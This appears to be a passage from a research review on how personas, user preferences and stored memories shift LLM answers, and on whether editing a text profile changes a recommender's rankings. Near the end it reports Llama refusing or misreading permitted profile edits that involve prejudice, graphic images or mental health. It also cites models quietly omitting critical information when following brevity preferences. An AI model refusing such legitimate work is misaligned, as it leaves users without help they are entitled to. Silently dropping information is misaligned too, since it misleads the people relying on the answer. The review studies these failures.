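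Translation may explain part of the difference in tone. It is less likely to explain the difference in chosen actions, because each answer was only a choice between three options, although the questions were still translated. Won and Hu did not compare the advice with that of real speakers, so their results can't show which method is more accurate. The two prompts are also far from paraphrases, because one is a request for an imitation and the other is simply written in Korean.

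### In the system prompt or in the user's message

*Position is Power* (Neumann and colleagues, 2025) found more bias when information about the user was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The type of bias depended on the wording. Explicit statements such as "You are talking to a man" had more effect on how the models portrayed groups, while stereotypical traits, such as a liking for action films and sport, had more effect on what the models would allocate to people.

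Weeber and colleagues found the opposite effect of placement, with more differences between groups when the cue was in the user's message. They attribute this to the cue coming later in the text. The lowest and highest counts in their study, one and 20, don't isolate the effect of placement, because the type of cue also changed, with names in one place and statements in the other.

Moving a description usually changes more than its position. In Weeber and colleagues' examples, a statement that begins "The user is" in the system prompt begins "I am" in the user's message, so it also appears to come from a different person. A description might have more influence in the system prompt, because developers train models to give that prompt more authority. But it might have more influence in the user's message, because volunteering a fact suggests that it matters to the question. Which effect is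 stronger could easily differ between models and tasks, so a travel company should test its client profiles in the position where it will use them.

### Which persona effects survive a new prompt

A more demanding test is whether a persona's effects in one prompt predict its effects in another. Zhou and colleagues originally gave a persona and a situation and asked which option "you" would choose. In the reworded prompt, they called the persona "the respondent" and asked for the respondent's selection. In a separate test, they kept the wording but replaced the four worked examples before each question.

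An effect here is the shift in log odds from changing one attribute of the persona. If *y* is an effect with the new prompt and *ŷ* is the prediction, the score (leaving out some weights) is

*Q*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ*y*².

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting that the persona has no effect scores 0. The simplest prediction is that each effect stays the same as with the original prompt. A more flexible one multiplies all the effects by a single number, which the researchers estimated from 181 questions. The table gives scores on 45 other questions for six models after their general training.

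| Model | Reworded, effects unchanged | Reworded, one multiplier | New examples, effects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.750 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3 | 0.279 | 0.810 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.774 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.800 |

In five of the six models, most of the pattern remained after the rewording. But the score uses squared errors, which makes the match look closer than it is. At a score of 0.70, the typical error is about 55% (√0.30) of the size of a typical effect.

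Qwen3 is the exception. A single multiplier raised its score from 0.279 to 0.810, because the rewording had changed the overall strength of its persona effects but left their relative sizes much the same. Anyone who had tested Qwen3 with only one of the prompts would have identified roughly which attributes matter but badly misjudged the size of their effects.

Giving each attribute its own multiplier for each type of question raised the scores after rewording by a further 0.015 to 0.046, but the best scores were still only 0.75 to 0.84. The researchers read the probabilities directly from the models, so random sampling of answers can't explain the remaining error. Some effects must have changed on particular questions in ways that no multiplier captures.

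The rewording also changed the task from answering as the persona to predicting the persona's answer, so it was not a pure paraphrase. This may not have mattered much, because in another test, on OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, measurements from prompts that gave the model the same role as a new prompt predicted the new prompt's effects no better than measurements from prompts that gave it the other role.

Zhou and colleagues also studied how much general training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect. After rewording, a newly estimated pattern of these changes predicted better than the old one in all six models. When only the examples changed, the old pattern still predicted better than a single multiplier for all attributes in four of the six. It also did so in all five models they tested with personas from different countries, using 16 attributes related to psychology, values and emotions.

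Simple correlations would not have shown the damage from rewording because, as with the salary questions, a large common component hid the differences of interest. When both the wording and the examples changed, the old and new patterns correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but at only 0.15 to 0.63 after the researchers subtracted the average.

The conversation's format mattered less to their conclusions. In 42 pairings, they had tested whether one model's pattern could predict another's, and the pattern usually predicted worse than a single multiplier. When they reran the trained models in a chat format, 40 of the 42 results kept the same sign.

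A sentence can also lose much of its effect when it is part of a long profile. In models without the general training, adding or replacing a trait in a full profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had in isolation. Some weakening is reasonable because the profile contains other relevant facts, but tests of single sentences may therefore be a poor guide to how models respond to real profiles.

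### Paraphrases and missing keywords

A paraphrase test is easier to pass than one that removes telltale keywords. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaDrive*, ran both on the same system.

PersonaDrive is a model trained to plan a car's path over the next four seconds from camera images, laser measurements and a passenger's request. The requests fall into nine categories, which combine three levels of urgency with three levels of concern for comfort. For example, someone racing to save a friend from an overdose and a parent with a badly burned child both want to go fast, but only the parent needs a smooth ride.

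MiniLM, a small language model, first converts the request into a list of numbers. One part of the system uses these numbers to stretch or shrink a set of standard paths, and another adjusts each point along them to make the ride gentler or rougher. The rest of the system combines the adjusted paths with what the sensors detect. The text can therefore change the path to varying degrees, although the training data has only nine categories.

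Lee and colleagues paraphrased 45 requests, and the output stayed in the same category for 40 of them (88.9%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 95%. The paraphrases also changed the number that controls urgency by a median of 0.156. This is larger than the normal spread within some categories, which ranges from 0.12 to 0.31, although Lee and colleagues describe it as smaller.

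They then removed telltale words such as "urgent", "gentle" and "careful" from 90 requests. The model chose the right category for 32.2% of them, against 11.1% by chance, and the right level of urgency for 60.0%, against 33.3% by chance. With 90 requests, gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance, so the model must have been using other parts of the text.

Some of those errors may be unavoidable, because removing a word can remove information. If a request says only that the passenger has a meeting, even a human driver couldn't be sure how urgent it is. Human accuracy on the same shortened requests would be a fairer standard than 100%. Comparing the model's accuracy on the full and shortened requests would show how much it drops when words are removed.

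The training data may explain part of the weakness. GPT-4o mini wrote the requests to fit the categories, and GPT-4o checked whether it could identify each request's category. Requests with obvious clues were probably the most likely to pass, so the model saw few subtle ones in training. Learning more than the category would also have done little to reduce the model's errors. When Lee and colleagues replaced the text with a plain category label, the average error in the planned path rose only from 2.39 to 2.54 metres.

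The researchers also tested the model on 27 requests that nine members of their lab had written freely. It chose the right category for 44.4% of these. It got at least one of urgency and comfort right for 85.2%, but random guessing would do so 56% of the time.

The paraphrase test measures only consistency. Keyword removal compares the output with a correct answer, so it can expose a system that relies on a few words. But an accuracy figure doesn't show whether a system would answer the same way if the request were phrased slightly differently. For example, a booking agent could choose quiet hotels for 70% of clients who dislike noise, yet change its choice for many of them with each new phrasing.

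Running both tests on the same profiles would separate these problems. For each client, the researcher could write several versions that contain "quiet" and several that express the same preference without it, then have people confirm that they all mean about the same thing. If the agent's choices varied little within each set but differed between the two, it would be relying on the word "quiet". If they varied as much within each set as between them, it would be sensitive to wording in general.

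## Details and preferences that have no bearing on the task

A researcher can reword a description or add an irrelevant detail to it, such as a client's favourite colour. Preferences that matter for some tasks but not for others are harder to handle. A client who likes jokes in her messages probably doesn't want them in a letter to the tax office.

### Names and favourite colours

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that give the model a persona. They define robustness to mean that irrelevant attributes don't affect performance on a task, and fidelity to mean that relevant attributes affect it in the expected way. For example, fidelity requires a model playing an uneducated person to do worse at physics than one playing a graduate.

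If *M*(*p*, *T*) is the model's accuracy on task *T* with persona *p*, and *M*(∅, *T*) is its accuracy with no persona, the robustness score is the worst result among the irrelevant personas:

robustness = min over *p* of [*M*(*p*, *T*) − *M*(∅, *T*)].

The fidelity score is a rank correlation between the expected and actual order of the personas' accuracies. It ranges from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order), and a robust model scores 0.

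The researchers tested nine open models on 27 tasks in maths, reasoning and factual knowledge, using twelve names and six favourite colours as the irrelevant attributes. The share of tasks significantly affected ranged from 14% (colours with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5) to 59% (colours with Llama 3.1 70B, and names with Llama 3.1 8B). The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. As in the last section, a name can signal a social group, but that shouldn't affect whether the model gets an algebra problem right.

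Because the score uses the worst persona, it exaggerates how often a typical name does harm. If names and colours had no effect, and each test had a 2.5% chance of wrongly reporting a drop, independent tests would show harm from at least one of twelve names in 26% of tasks, and from at least one of six colours in 14%. The tests share a baseline, so the real figures are probably lower. Chance can't plausibly explain 59%, but it could explain much of the 14%. In a regression that didn't single out the worst persona, names and colours also lowered performance on average.

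Any extra sentence might have had a similar effect, so these results don't show that the models reacted to the colours themselves. Changing green to blue would test that more directly.

Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The researchers also tried two methods, separately and together: telling the model that irrelevant attributes should not affect its answers, and having it answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. These methods helped only the two models with at least 70 billion parameters, and generally made the smaller ones worse. Revising an answer also tended to reduce fidelity, probably because the model stayed too close to its first attempt.

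Irrelevant personas can affect agents as well. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026), demographic personas typically changed scores on database and operating system tasks by 2% to 5%, but lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy in a card game by up to 26.2%. *Who's Asking?* (2025) covers descriptions of the user rather than roles given to the model. Llama 4's accuracy on a set of short factual questions fell from 22.2% to 19.7% when the prompt included a description unrelated to the question. In the study's worst case, accuracy on questions about medical research fell by 55% of its original value.

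### True preferences in the wrong place

*BenchPreS* (2026) tested whether models can tell when a preference applies. Yoon, Hong and colleagues wrote ten user profiles with an average of 152 attributes each. Five attributes per profile were preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname, and the rest were facts about the user. They paired every profile with 39 formal writing tasks, such as asking a court clerk for more time or applying to a bank for a loan.

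Three of the researchers independently judged which preferences suited which tasks, and the benchmark includes only cases where they all agreed. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then checked which preferences appeared in each response. The two scores are

misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied / all suitable preferences.

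A model that ignored every preference would have a perfect misapplication rate of 0%, but its appropriate application rate would also be 0%. A model that applied every preference would score 100% on both. The difference between the rates is zero in each case, so it is a better measure than either rate alone of whether a model can tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones.

| Model | Wrongly applied | Rightly applied | Difference (points) |
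|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 26.5 |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 60.3% | 86.1% | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.2% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.3% | 87.4% | 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 49.8% | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0% | 68.8% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 84.6% | 82.9% | −1.8 |

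Mistral 7B had the lowest misapplication rate, mainly because it applied few preferences of any kind. GPT-5.2 was the most selective, but with an average of 3.3 unsuitable preferences per task, its typical letter still included more than one. Forgetting can't explain the errors, because all ten models could list the preferences when asked.

A simple instruction to apply only suitable preferences greatly reduced misapplication. Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate fell from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its appropriate application rate fell only from 88.7% to 84.9%. It went from the least selective of the four models tested this way to the most selective. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misapplication rate fell to 14.0%, GPT-5.2's to 21.5% and DeepSeek V3.2's to 40.7%.

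Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as rules that apply everywhere. For Gemini, at least, this seems to be mostly a default that an instruction can override. Applying a preference everywhere is also a fairly literal reading of the profile, since "prefers a humorous tone" doesn't mention any exceptions, but the user would still be unhappy to find jokes in a letter to a court.

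The software that stores preferences can add to the problem. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked models questions unrelated to the user's interests and scored how well they avoided needless personal references. GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without any stored memories and between 38.0 and 77.6 with four different memory systems. These systems often retrieved memories even when none were relevant. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a median failure rate of 53% across 18 models in tests where memories from one area of life could wrongly affect answers about another. They searched for examples that made models fail, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

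Formal letters are also unusually clear cases. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, the model had used that person's stored memories for only one answer.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without |
|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% |
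| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% |

The rest were ties. The researchers picked questions where memories changed the answer substantially, so the results may not hold for typical questions. They still suggest that applying more of a profile often makes an answer worse for the person the profile describes. Automatic judges chose the answers with memories much more often than the participants did, so a benchmark that relies on such judges could reward too much personalization.

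### Do preferences change factual answers?

A user may not notice when a preference has made a model's answer wrong. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a user preference. The preference might affect how to explain the answer, but never which answer was correct. Their breakage rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the preference but incorrectly with it.

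The rate was about 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, 11.5% for GPT-4o mini and 26% for Mistral 7B. In most models, irrelevant preferences, such as a taste in travel or entertainment, were about as harmful as relevant ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 5.5% and 5.6%.

These figures probably overstate the harm. The measure counts answers that go from right to wrong but not those that go from wrong to right. If seven in every 100 correct answers were lucky guesses among four options, a model guessing again would get about five of them wrong, even if the preference did no harm. Models were also less likely to state one of the lettered options when they had a preference to follow, so some of the answers counted as wrong were formatting failures.

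The type of preference still mattered for some questions. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, preferences for clear or concise answers did the least damage, while requests for context or practical examples did more. *Remembered as Brief* (2026), however, tested stored preferences for short answers in 100 scenarios and found that they could make models leave out critical information, usually without telling the user. The effect was much larger in Gemini and DeepSeek models than in Claude Haiku.

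Okite and colleagues' solution is for a model to answer without seeing the preference, then edit the answer to suit the user in a second step. This reduced Llama 70B's breakage rate to about 1%. Some of that improvement comes from how breakage is measured. The measure includes only questions that the model gets right without a preference, so the editing step nearly always starts from a correct answer. But starting from a correct answer is also why the method is useful when the preference concerns only presentation. It would work less well for a hotel booking, where the client's preferences should affect the choice itself.

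### Word attraction

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* that models apply preferences where they don't belong because words in a stored preference become more likely to appear in the answer, even when the preference is irrelevant.

In their example, a user likes a lively home and often organises small reunions. She says her cat has been moody and asks for Valentine's Day gift ideas for it. Words such as "lively" and "reunion" have almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the stored preference, but including it makes them much more likely and shifts the advice towards a party.

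In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that any word in a prompt becomes more likely in the output. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more likely answer. Such words often became 10 to 100 times more likely, but most remained unlikely because their initial probability was usually between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Niu and colleagues also found that 3% to 10% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, were responsible for most of the effect. They tested only GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with at most 13 billion parameters.

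The cat example is weak evidence that attraction causes the problem. Feng and colleagues chose the words by hand and examined only one case. More importantly, those words would also become more likely if the model had wrongly concluded that the user wanted a party for her cat, so their rise in probability doesn't show which explanation is right.

Another of their results is hard to explain by attraction alone. They asked models to classify whether a preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people were correct 86% of the time, GPT-5 12%, GPT-4.1 28% and DeepSeek V3 38%. The models only had to pick a category, so they wrote no advice in which the words "lively" and "reunion" could appear.

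Their remedy also targets the decision. The model considers how the user would probably have phrased the request if she had wanted the preference to count, and how plausible it is that someone with her preferences would want that. It then chooses a category before writing the answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy on preferences it should ignore rose to 70%, and GPT-5's to 50%. The method also fixed about 80% of a set of known failures from a commercial assistant.

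### Deciding and writing

In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) tested whether models fail to recognise that a preference is irrelevant, wrongly decide to apply it, or correctly decide to leave it out but include it anyway. They used four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and data from BenchPreS and from Feng and colleagues.

The models did well when they only had to label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress". Gemma 4 31B correctly labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS. But when it wrote the letters without labelling the preferences first, a judge scored the presence of those same preferences at 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

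The models still had the relevant information when they were preparing to write, since a simple classifier trained on their internal activations could tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. The researchers then asked the models to label the preferences and write the response in a single call. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data set, the model followed a wrong label more often than it failed to follow a correct one, so most of the failures came from deciding wrongly which preferences were suitable.

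The request for a response seems to be what changes the decision. For each preference, Jang and colleagues calculated

*s* = log P(Apply) − log P(Suppress),

which is above zero when the model favours applying it. They compared a prompt that asked only for labels with one that also asked for a personalised response. The model didn't have to write the response, because the score comes from the moment before it chooses a label. For Ministral 3 8B on BenchPreS, the mention of a response raised the average score by 3.03. A shift of that size would take a preference with a 20% chance of an "Apply" label to about 84%. Asking the model to write a fixed sentence after the labels instead raised the score by only 0.11, so the extra step was not the cause.

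Scores rose for both suitable and unsuitable preferences, so the model could still rank them about as well as before. But too many unsuitable ones now scored above zero. The shift appeared in every combination of model and data set, but its size ranged from 0.30 to 5.17.

If the ranking is intact, subtracting a constant from every score should correct many of the decisions. Jang and colleagues estimated the constant from separate examples. With this correction, the share of unsuitable preferences that Ministral 3 8B suppressed on BenchPreS rose from 15% to 71%, and Gemma's share rose from 86% to 95%. The gains were smaller on Feng and colleagues' data, where the correction did not change Gemma's results when the preferences were explicit statements.

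A simpler remedy is to ask for the labels in a separate call and then put them in the prompt for the response. The table shows how strongly the responses reflected unsuitable preferences, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), averaged over the four models.

| Data | Response only | Labels and response in one call | Labels in a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPreS | 9.3 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Feng and colleagues, stated preferences | 8.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
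| Feng and colleagues, preferences implied by past conversations | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The BenchPreS result is strong evidence that word attraction wasn't the main cause there. The unsuitable preferences were still in the prompt, so their words should have attracted the models just as much, but few of those preferences affected the letters. On the other data, using a separate call was hardly better than using a single one. The models' labels for those preferences were less accurate to begin with, and attraction may account for some of what remains.

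An ordinary assistant doesn't write labels before it answers, so the decision that Jang and colleagues measured may differ from what happens when a model simply responds. Their finding that models judge relevance well in isolation also seems to conflict with GPT-5's 12% on the earlier test. The number of categories may explain much of the difference, because an unsure model can choose "support" as a compromise when there are three categories but not when there are two.

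More capable models show a similar gap between choosing and writing. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair came with the same preference and the same request, but the preference suited only one of them. When the models chose from four prepared replies, they got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own replies, they got both right in only 3.6% to 18.3%, and usually applied the preference in both situations.

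In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market. When her wristband has only enough credit for the self-service urn, Claude Opus 5 correctly chooses the reply that recommends the urn. But when it writes its own reply, it tells her to skip the urn and have coffee later at another shop.

The researchers scored strictly, counting even implicit reliance on a preference as using it and excluding replies that offered two options without choosing one, although some users would find such replies helpful. The two sets of success rates are therefore not directly comparable. But the models applied the preference in both situations in 71.8% to 92.2% of the pairs where they had chosen both prepared replies correctly. This fits Jang and colleagues' account, though replies without explicit labels can't rule out attraction.

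A travel company could use a separate call to ask its agent which parts of a client's profile matter for a booking. It would also need to check that the agent doesn't leave out preferences that do matter. Gemma wrongly suppressed 12% of the suitable preferences in BenchPreS when it only had to label them. A client whose request for a quiet room was left out would be worse off than one whose agent mentioned her favourite colour.

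## Editing the profile that a recommender reads

A recommender that reads a profile usually works in four steps. A language model summarises the user's history as text, the user edits the text, a second model scores each item against it, and the software sorts the items by score. The user normally sees only the sorted list, so an edit has no visible effect unless it changes the order.

### Why a changed score may not change the ranking

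Suppose the travel company also shows its clients a ranked list of hotels. A client adds "prefers quiet hotels" to her profile, and the predicted rating of a hotel on a courtyard rises from 3.9 to 4.2. But the rating of a hotel above a bar also rises, from 4.1 to 4.4, and that hotel stays at the top of the list.

We can split the score of item *i* for profile *p* into four parts:

*s*ₚᵢ = μ + *a*ₚ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ₚᵢ.

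Here μ is the average of all the scores, *a*ₚ is how far the scores for this profile lie above or below that average, *b*ᵢ is the same for the item, and *c*ₚᵢ is whatever remains. For two items and one profile, the difference in score is

*s*ₚᵢ − *s*ₚⱼ = (*b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ) + (*c*ₚᵢ − *c*ₚⱼ).

The profile's own term cancels out, and the item terms don't depend on the profile, so an edit can reorder the list only through *c*, the profile-item interaction. In the example, the edit changed only *a*, so the order stayed the same.

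### Asking for more or less of 94 topics

*SteerEval* tests whether edits change the order of recommendations. Zhou and colleagues took ten users of the film site MovieLens and had Llama 3.1 8B summarise each user's first 50 films and ratings in a paragraph. They then added a sentence asking for more or less of a topic. Of the 94 topics, 19 were genres and 75 were content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where viewers vote on whether a film contains things such as ghosts or the death of a dog. Pairing every user with every topic gave 940 scenarios for each condition.

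In each scenario, the recommender ranked 100 films, 50 of which matched the topic. The measure, AUC, is the share of all pairs of one matching and one non-matching film in which the matching film ranks higher. It is 1 if all the matching films come first, 0 if they all come last, and about 0.5 for a random order. With 50 films of each kind, a change of 0.02 means that matching films moved an average of one place.

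By default, Llama predicted each film's rating from the profile, the title and a short description. The table shows the average change in AUC for this version and for variants that each differ from it in one way. The change should be positive for "more" and negative for "less".

| Version | "More" | "Less" |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Embedding similarity instead of predicted ratings | +0.064 | +0.047 |
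| One-sentence profile | +0.065 | −0.023 |
| Llama words the added sentence | +0.042 | −0.020 |
| Llama rewrites the whole profile | +0.059 | −0.038 |
| Stronger wording ("only" or "no") | +0.057 | −0.033 |
| Film descriptions state whether the topic applies | +0.130 | −0.168 |

The default version moved rankings in the right direction for 89 topics when asked for more of the topic and for 76 when asked for less. The average effect was small. Matching films rose 2.4 places out of 100 after a request for more and fell 1.3 after a request for less. Requests about genres worked better than requests about content warnings. Asking for more of a genre put about two extra matching films in the top ten, which a user would notice.

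Zhou and colleagues treat the 940 scenarios as independent, although they all use the same ten people. The results are therefore better evidence about the range of topics than of users. Differences of 0.01 between versions may also not recur with other profiles.

### Why "no mysteries" can bring more mysteries

The recommender that used embedding similarity handled requests for "more" better than the default did, but it moved films up the list when users asked to avoid them. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to texts about similar things. The recommender scores each film by how close its vector is to the profile's. This takes much less computation than asking a language model about every film, but mentioning a topic brings the profile's vector closer to those of films about that topic, even if the user mentions it only to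 reject it.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to the way these models learn what words mean from the words around them. As a result, "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get very similar vectors despite their opposite meanings. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested models that match text to sounds and found that negating a query moved its vector only 30% as far as replacing its content did.

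The word "not" does leave a trace. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that match text to images and found that adding "not" shifted the vector in a similar direction for different concepts (the average cosine similarity was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction). This may be why the trace is of little use. Suppose that adding "no mysteries" moves the profile's vector by *m* + *n*, where *m* comes from mentioning mysteries and *n* from the word "no". The score of a film with vector *d* then changes by

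*m* · *d* + *n* · *d*.

For a mystery film, *m* · *d* is large and positive. To cancel it, *n* would have to point away from mysteries here, and away from war films when the user rejects those. It can't do both if it is much the same whatever the user rejects. Real embeddings aren't simple sums like this, but the example shows how a model can register a negation and still rank the wrong films higher.

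Newer embedding models still have trouble with negation. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added documents with negated facts to several search collections. Scores for Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell by 0.07 to 0.25 on one measure of how much of the needed information the top 20 results cover. Scores for a plain keyword search fell by the same amount or slightly less. The negations were in the documents, not the query, so the test can't show how often a current model would misread an edited profile.

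One remedy is to handle the rejected topic separately. *E-SENS* (2026) splits a query into what the user wants and what the user excludes, then penalises documents that match the excluded part. The split has to be reliable, and the penalty can also lower a good result that mentions the excluded topic only in passing. In *TEARS*, Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024) found that the instruction "Less" followed by a genre moved that genre's films up, because naming the genre was enough to raise it. They moved the films down by subtracting the instruction's vector instead of adding it. They suggest that a sentiment classifier could decide when to subtract, but a real profile often contains likes and dislikes in the same sentence.

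### Was Llama ignoring the edit?

Llama's predicted ratings did not have this problem on average, but the edits still had a weak effect. Stronger wording made little difference. "Only" raised the AUC by 0.057 and "more" by 0.047, even though a recommender that followed "only" literally would rank every matching film first. Zhou and colleagues report a larger difference between "no" and "less".

Rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence. The researchers suggest this is because a rewrite removes statements that conflict with the new preference. But a rewrite takes more effort from the user unless a language model does it, and models tend to change more than they are asked to. AUC measures only whether films match the topic, so it would miss any other changes the rewrite caused.

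A weak response could mean that Llama failed to follow the edit, or that it lacked the information to identify which films the edit applied to. To separate these explanations, Zhou and colleagues added a statement to each film's description saying whether the topic applied. The effect of "more" almost tripled, and the effect of "less" became six times as large. For content warnings alone, the effect of "less" grew tenfold, from −0.017 to −0.172.

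Much of the weakness therefore came from missing information about the films. Without the extra statements, a request to avoid films where the dog dies changed the AUC by only −0.001, probably because a short plot description rarely mentions the dog. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and a current large model would contain far more information about films.

The extra statements also made the task easier by repeating the topic in nearly the same words as the edit. But word matching alone would have ranked the unwanted films higher, as it seems to have done with embeddings, so Llama must have made some use of the negation. Even with this help, it was far from avoiding those films completely, which would have lowered the AUC by about 0.5 if it started near 0.5.

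Safety training caused a different failure. When Zhou and colleagues asked Llama to edit the profiles, it often refused or misread requests that involved prejudice, graphic images or mental health, especially requests for more of that content, so they excluded 53 content warnings. Including them barely changed the averages, but a user whose edit is refused can't use the profile to change their recommendations.

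To test whether an edit left the user's other tastes unchanged, the researchers included the film each user actually watched next and recorded its position among the 50 films in the same group (those that matched the topic or those that didn't). If the edit only moves matching films as a group, this position should stay the same. It changed by one place or less in three of the four situations. In the fourth, where the user asked for more of a topic that the film matched, its average position fell from 21.1 to 24.5.

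Zhou and colleagues consider these changes small, but the edit removed about three quarters of the improvement that the original profile had made to the film's position. A random order would put the film at 25.5 on average, and the original profile had improved on that by only 4.4 places. The figure comes from 100 scenarios and is noisy. This loss could mean that a request for more mysteries pushes the recommender towards typical mysteries and away from the ones this user would like.

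### A crime profile that raised every rating

*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* describes a recommender called UPR, a version of the small language model GPT-2 fine-tuned to predict ratings from 1 to 5. Its prompt contains a user's profile and an item's title. To test edits, the researchers picked 200 users whose profiles didn't mention a feature, such as comedy, and had another model add a liking for it. UPR then ranked 200 items, half of which had the feature. For every feature they tried, more of the top ten items had it after the edit than before.

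Changing a like to a dislike had only a minor effect. The researchers attributed this to the training data, in which nearly all the profiles were positive.

In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) came close to UPR's published accuracy but got a very different result when they edited a profile. They wrote a profile of someone who likes romantic comedies, then replaced it with one that called crime and mystery thrillers the person's favourite genre. UPR used each profile to predict ratings for 110 films in each of three genres. This version of the model also received a description of each film, so it had some evidence of the film's genre.

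| Films | Average rating, romance profile | Change with crime profile | Change in average position (of 330) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.096 | +0.059 | None |
| Action | 4.008 | +0.066 | 3.9 places lower |
| Crime | 3.999 | +0.086 | 3.9 places higher |

Crime films gained slightly more than the others, but the differences between genres could easily be due to chance. Romances still had the highest average rating, and crime films' share of the top 50 rose only from 28% to 30%. Another edit, which added action scenes and thrillers to the romantic comedies, raised the ratings of all three genres by about 0.2.

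### Splitting the ratings into parts

To find out why, Mamie and van den Bergh had UPR rate 24 items with each of 25 real profiles, then worked out how much of the variation in the ratings came from each of the terms *a*, *b* and *c*.

| What UPR read about each item | Item (*b*) | Profile (*a*) | Interaction (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 48.3% | 47.6% | 4.1% |
| Title and description | 35.5% | 48.5% | 16.1% |

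The profile had a large effect, but mostly by raising or lowering the predicted ratings of all films together. Mamie and van den Bergh conclude that editing it changes how high the predicted ratings are but not which films rank highest.

But these percentages understate the interaction's importance, because the profile term doesn't affect the order of anyone's list. Without that term, the interaction makes up 8% of the remaining variation when UPR read only titles and 31% when it also read descriptions. Two users of the version that read descriptions could therefore get noticeably different lists. The edit test suggests that these differences have little to do with the genres the users ask for. Some may come from particular words in the profile.

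An edit could fail because it doesn't change the model's internal representation of the user, or because the change doesn't affect the ratings. Mamie and van den Bergh tested the second possibility by changing the representation directly. They subtracted the average activations for romance profiles from those for crime profiles and added multiples of the difference while UPR was processing the profile. The probability that the user preferred crime, as estimated from the activations by a simple classifier, rose from 6% to 100%. Yet the average position of crime films moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330.

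The classifier's response was partly guaranteed, because the researchers added the same difference that it uses to tell the groups apart. The ratings didn't change at all, which is more informative. This makes it less likely that the edits were too subtle, although some other change to the activations might have worked.

### Learning only from films people chose

Mamie and van den Bergh then tested whether UPR personalises its rankings at all. For each of 200 users, they mixed one film the user had liked with 99 the user had never rated. The table shows where each method placed the liked film on average, where 1 is the top of the list and 0.5 is the average expected from random ranking.

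| Method | What it learned to do | Average placement |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorisation | Rank items | 0.806 |
| Most popular films | Nothing about the user | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorisation | Predict ratings | 0.547 |
| UPR with titles | Predict ratings | 0.542 |
| UPR with titles and descriptions | Predict ratings | 0.510 |

They blame the training objective. Every example in the training data is a film that somebody chose to watch and review. A romance fan who avoids horror never rates horror films, so the data doesn't show that she dislikes them. The model can therefore predict ratings quite well by learning that some people rate generously and some films are good, without comparing the profile with the film.

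The two forms of matrix factorisation support this explanation, since neither reads text and the one trained to rank did much better than the other. Part of its lead probably comes from popularity, because the liked films had about twice as many ratings as the others. No method in the table both reads a profile and was trained to rank, so the test can't show that a different objective would make edits work.

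*SteerEval* suggests that predicting ratings isn't a problem in itself. Its default recommender, Llama 3.1 8B, also sorts films by predicted rating, and edits did change its rankings. Llama had no fine-tuning on this kind of data, but it is also about 65 times the size of GPT-2, and the difference in size may be just as important as the lack of fine-tuning.

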